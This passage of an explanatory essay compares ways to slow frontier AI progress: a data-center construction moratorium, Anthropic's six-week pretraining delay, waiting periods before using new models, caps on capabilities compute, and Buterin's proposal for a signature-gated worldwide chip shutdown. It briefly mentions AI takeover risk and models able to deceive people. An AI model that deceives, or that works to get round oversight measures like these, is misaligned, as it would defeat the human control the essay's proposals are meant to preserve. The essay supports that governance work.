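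The Sanders moratorium is somewhere between the two. It would stop the construction of American data centers and most exports of AI chips, but not chip production in Taiwan. Some chips might end up in warehouses, and companies could spend the pause securing power so that they could build quickly afterward.

Even a 56-fold jump wouldn't take AI past where it would have been without a pause, because two years of normal growth, at 15-fold a year, would have increased effective compute 225-fold. But an overhang makes progress sudden instead of gradual, because developers skip the intermediate models that researchers could have learned from. Governments could avoid most of this problem by raising the cap in steps instead of removing it all at once, if they were willing to keep enforcing it.

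### Safety advocates and the moratorium

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagreed about the Sanders moratorium as soon as he announced it. Some critics thought even a full year without construction would delay frontier capabilities by only months, since existing data centers would keep running. The simple model gives a similar estimate. If 41 to 59 percent of progress continues during a freeze, a one-year freeze delays developers by five to seven months, or less if they can enlarge their training runs with chips they already have.

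The critics also asked what Sanders would do with the extra months, and pointed out that the bill wouldn't slow China. Much of the opposition to data centers is about water and electricity, and the critics worried most that other limits on compute would come to look like left-wing environmentalism, making a treaty on superintelligence harder to pass. Some still hoped that the bill would make a pause easier to discuss, as long as it didn't become law.

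Others were more sympathetic to limiting hardware because they thought developers already have most of the algorithms they need and mainly lack compute. They too doubted that anyone would use the pause for safety work.

People also disagree about when to slow AI progress. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for limits on research compute that change as AI develops, because pauses don't give people the most time when AI's capabilities are most critical. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in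 2027. If the forecast is right, there is little time left to save for later, and a halt to construction would come too late to affect most of the chips that matter.

### Six weeks or three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

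*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week pause in pretraining is a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

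The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is how long one training run has to wait, and it may well cost Anthropic that much of its commercial lead. But its researchers can keep running experiments and using existing models, and when pretraining starts in January it can include what they have learned since November. What they lose is mainly the help of the new model. Suppose it would make their research 6 percent faster. Getting it 42 days late would then cost them 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. (The AI Futures Project's model is far more complicated, but this is probably the main reason its answer is so small.)

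The delay could still improve safety. If 100 people from capabilities teams work on safety for only those six weeks, that shifts about 12 person-years of work from capabilities to safety. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. The staff moves are better evidence against this than the date, since the company would hardly need to move staff for an ordinary gap.

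Amodei also proposed that after training a much more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects such a rule to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

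Because the waiting period restricts only capabilities work, safety researchers could presumably use the new model from the first day. A limit on chips or electricity cannot restrict capabilities work without also restricting safety research.

### How much compute safety research needs

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to safety research. Gan assumes 5 percent of a frontier developer's total. In a hypothetical example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use 4 percent for all research that doesn't advance capabilities. Four percent of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 would be about 48,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the size of the British supercomputer Isambard-AI. Even a small share of a frontier developer's compute is therefore far more than most universities have.

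Companies haven't always given safety research the compute they promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

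Safety researchers also need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

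If safety researchers can learn enough from existing models, they mainly need inference and small training runs. A cut in total capacity would make both more expensive, while a cap on large training runs would not affect them. This favors a cap on new training over a cut in total capacity. The argument weakens over time, though, because some dangerous behavior may appear only in stronger models, and a cap would prevent researchers from studying those models.

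Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research at 15 percent of each company's compute, instead of limiting the company's total compute. They roughly estimate that imposing this cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more durable.

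They illustrate the idea with a somewhat looser limit, which cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute and raises other research from 4 to 11 percent. (Most of the rest goes to customers.) Assume that labor stays the same and that the exponent of 0.45 in Tadepalli's formula applies to both kinds of research:

- capabilities: (19 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.58 of the former speed
- safety: (11 ÷ 4)^0.45 ≈ 1.58 times the former speed
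- safety progress for each unit of capabilities progress: 1.58 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 2.7 times as much

A proportional cut in all compute would leave that ratio at 1. The exponent for safety research is a guess, and labor would probably move too, but the advantage is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, classify it with the help of AI, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Any work that improves capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This would close a loophole, but it would also restrict safety research that makes models more useful. On the proposal's website, they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's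 total compute, a developer could use 21 percent for capabilities under a 15 percent cap, which would weaken the limit but not defeat it.

Gan considers whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capabilities unchanged. In a scenario that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. In one that starts at 25 percent, the chance falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Taking compute from capabilities research delays better services for customers, but Gan finds that it can still sacrifice less than taking compute from customers directly if research uses a large enough share. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts suggest that research does use enough,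 since at least 73 percent of the developer's compute spending went to something other than paying customers.

IFP, a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress, proposes that governments act only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They would then encourage companies to shift compute and staff from that research to work such as serving users and developing new applications. This could support defensive technology, for example by giving hospitals and software maintainers more access to existing models. But cheaper access would also help attackers unless providers screened them out.

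### A temporary worldwide cut

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a much blunter measure in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wants the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if AI becomes critically dangerous. He would use this only if milder measures, such as legal liability for harm, weren't enough.

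In one version, every new industrial AI chip would need fresh digital signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's on. The requirement would not apply to consumer devices, which is one reason he aims for less than 100 percent.

Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a 90 percent cut in chips would slow software progress to about 35 percent of its former speed if labor stayed the same, and a 99 percent cut would slow it to 13 percent. If AI agents did all the labor and lost the same share of their chips, progress would fall to 10 percent and 1 percent, respectively. Two years under a 90 percent cut would then bring two to nine months of normal software progress. The cut would also make large training runs much harder, so it would slow capabilities far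 more than a halt to construction would.

Buterin's proposal would slow most safety research about as much as capabilities research. Because one set of signatures would control every chip, nobody could exempt a safety team, a hospital or a vaccine laboratory. His case therefore depends on what people can do with little compute, such as negotiating treaties, preparing for pandemics and making software more secure. His essay is mainly about defensive technologies like these, and he thinks people would work on them much harder in an emergency.

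The measure also needs chips with a built-in signature check, which manufacturers don't make yet. Older chips would keep running without the check, so governments couldn't use the measure against an intelligence explosion in 2027. It would create the largest overhang of any proposal here, because the idle chips would still be in their data centers and the next set of signatures would turn them all back on in the same week.
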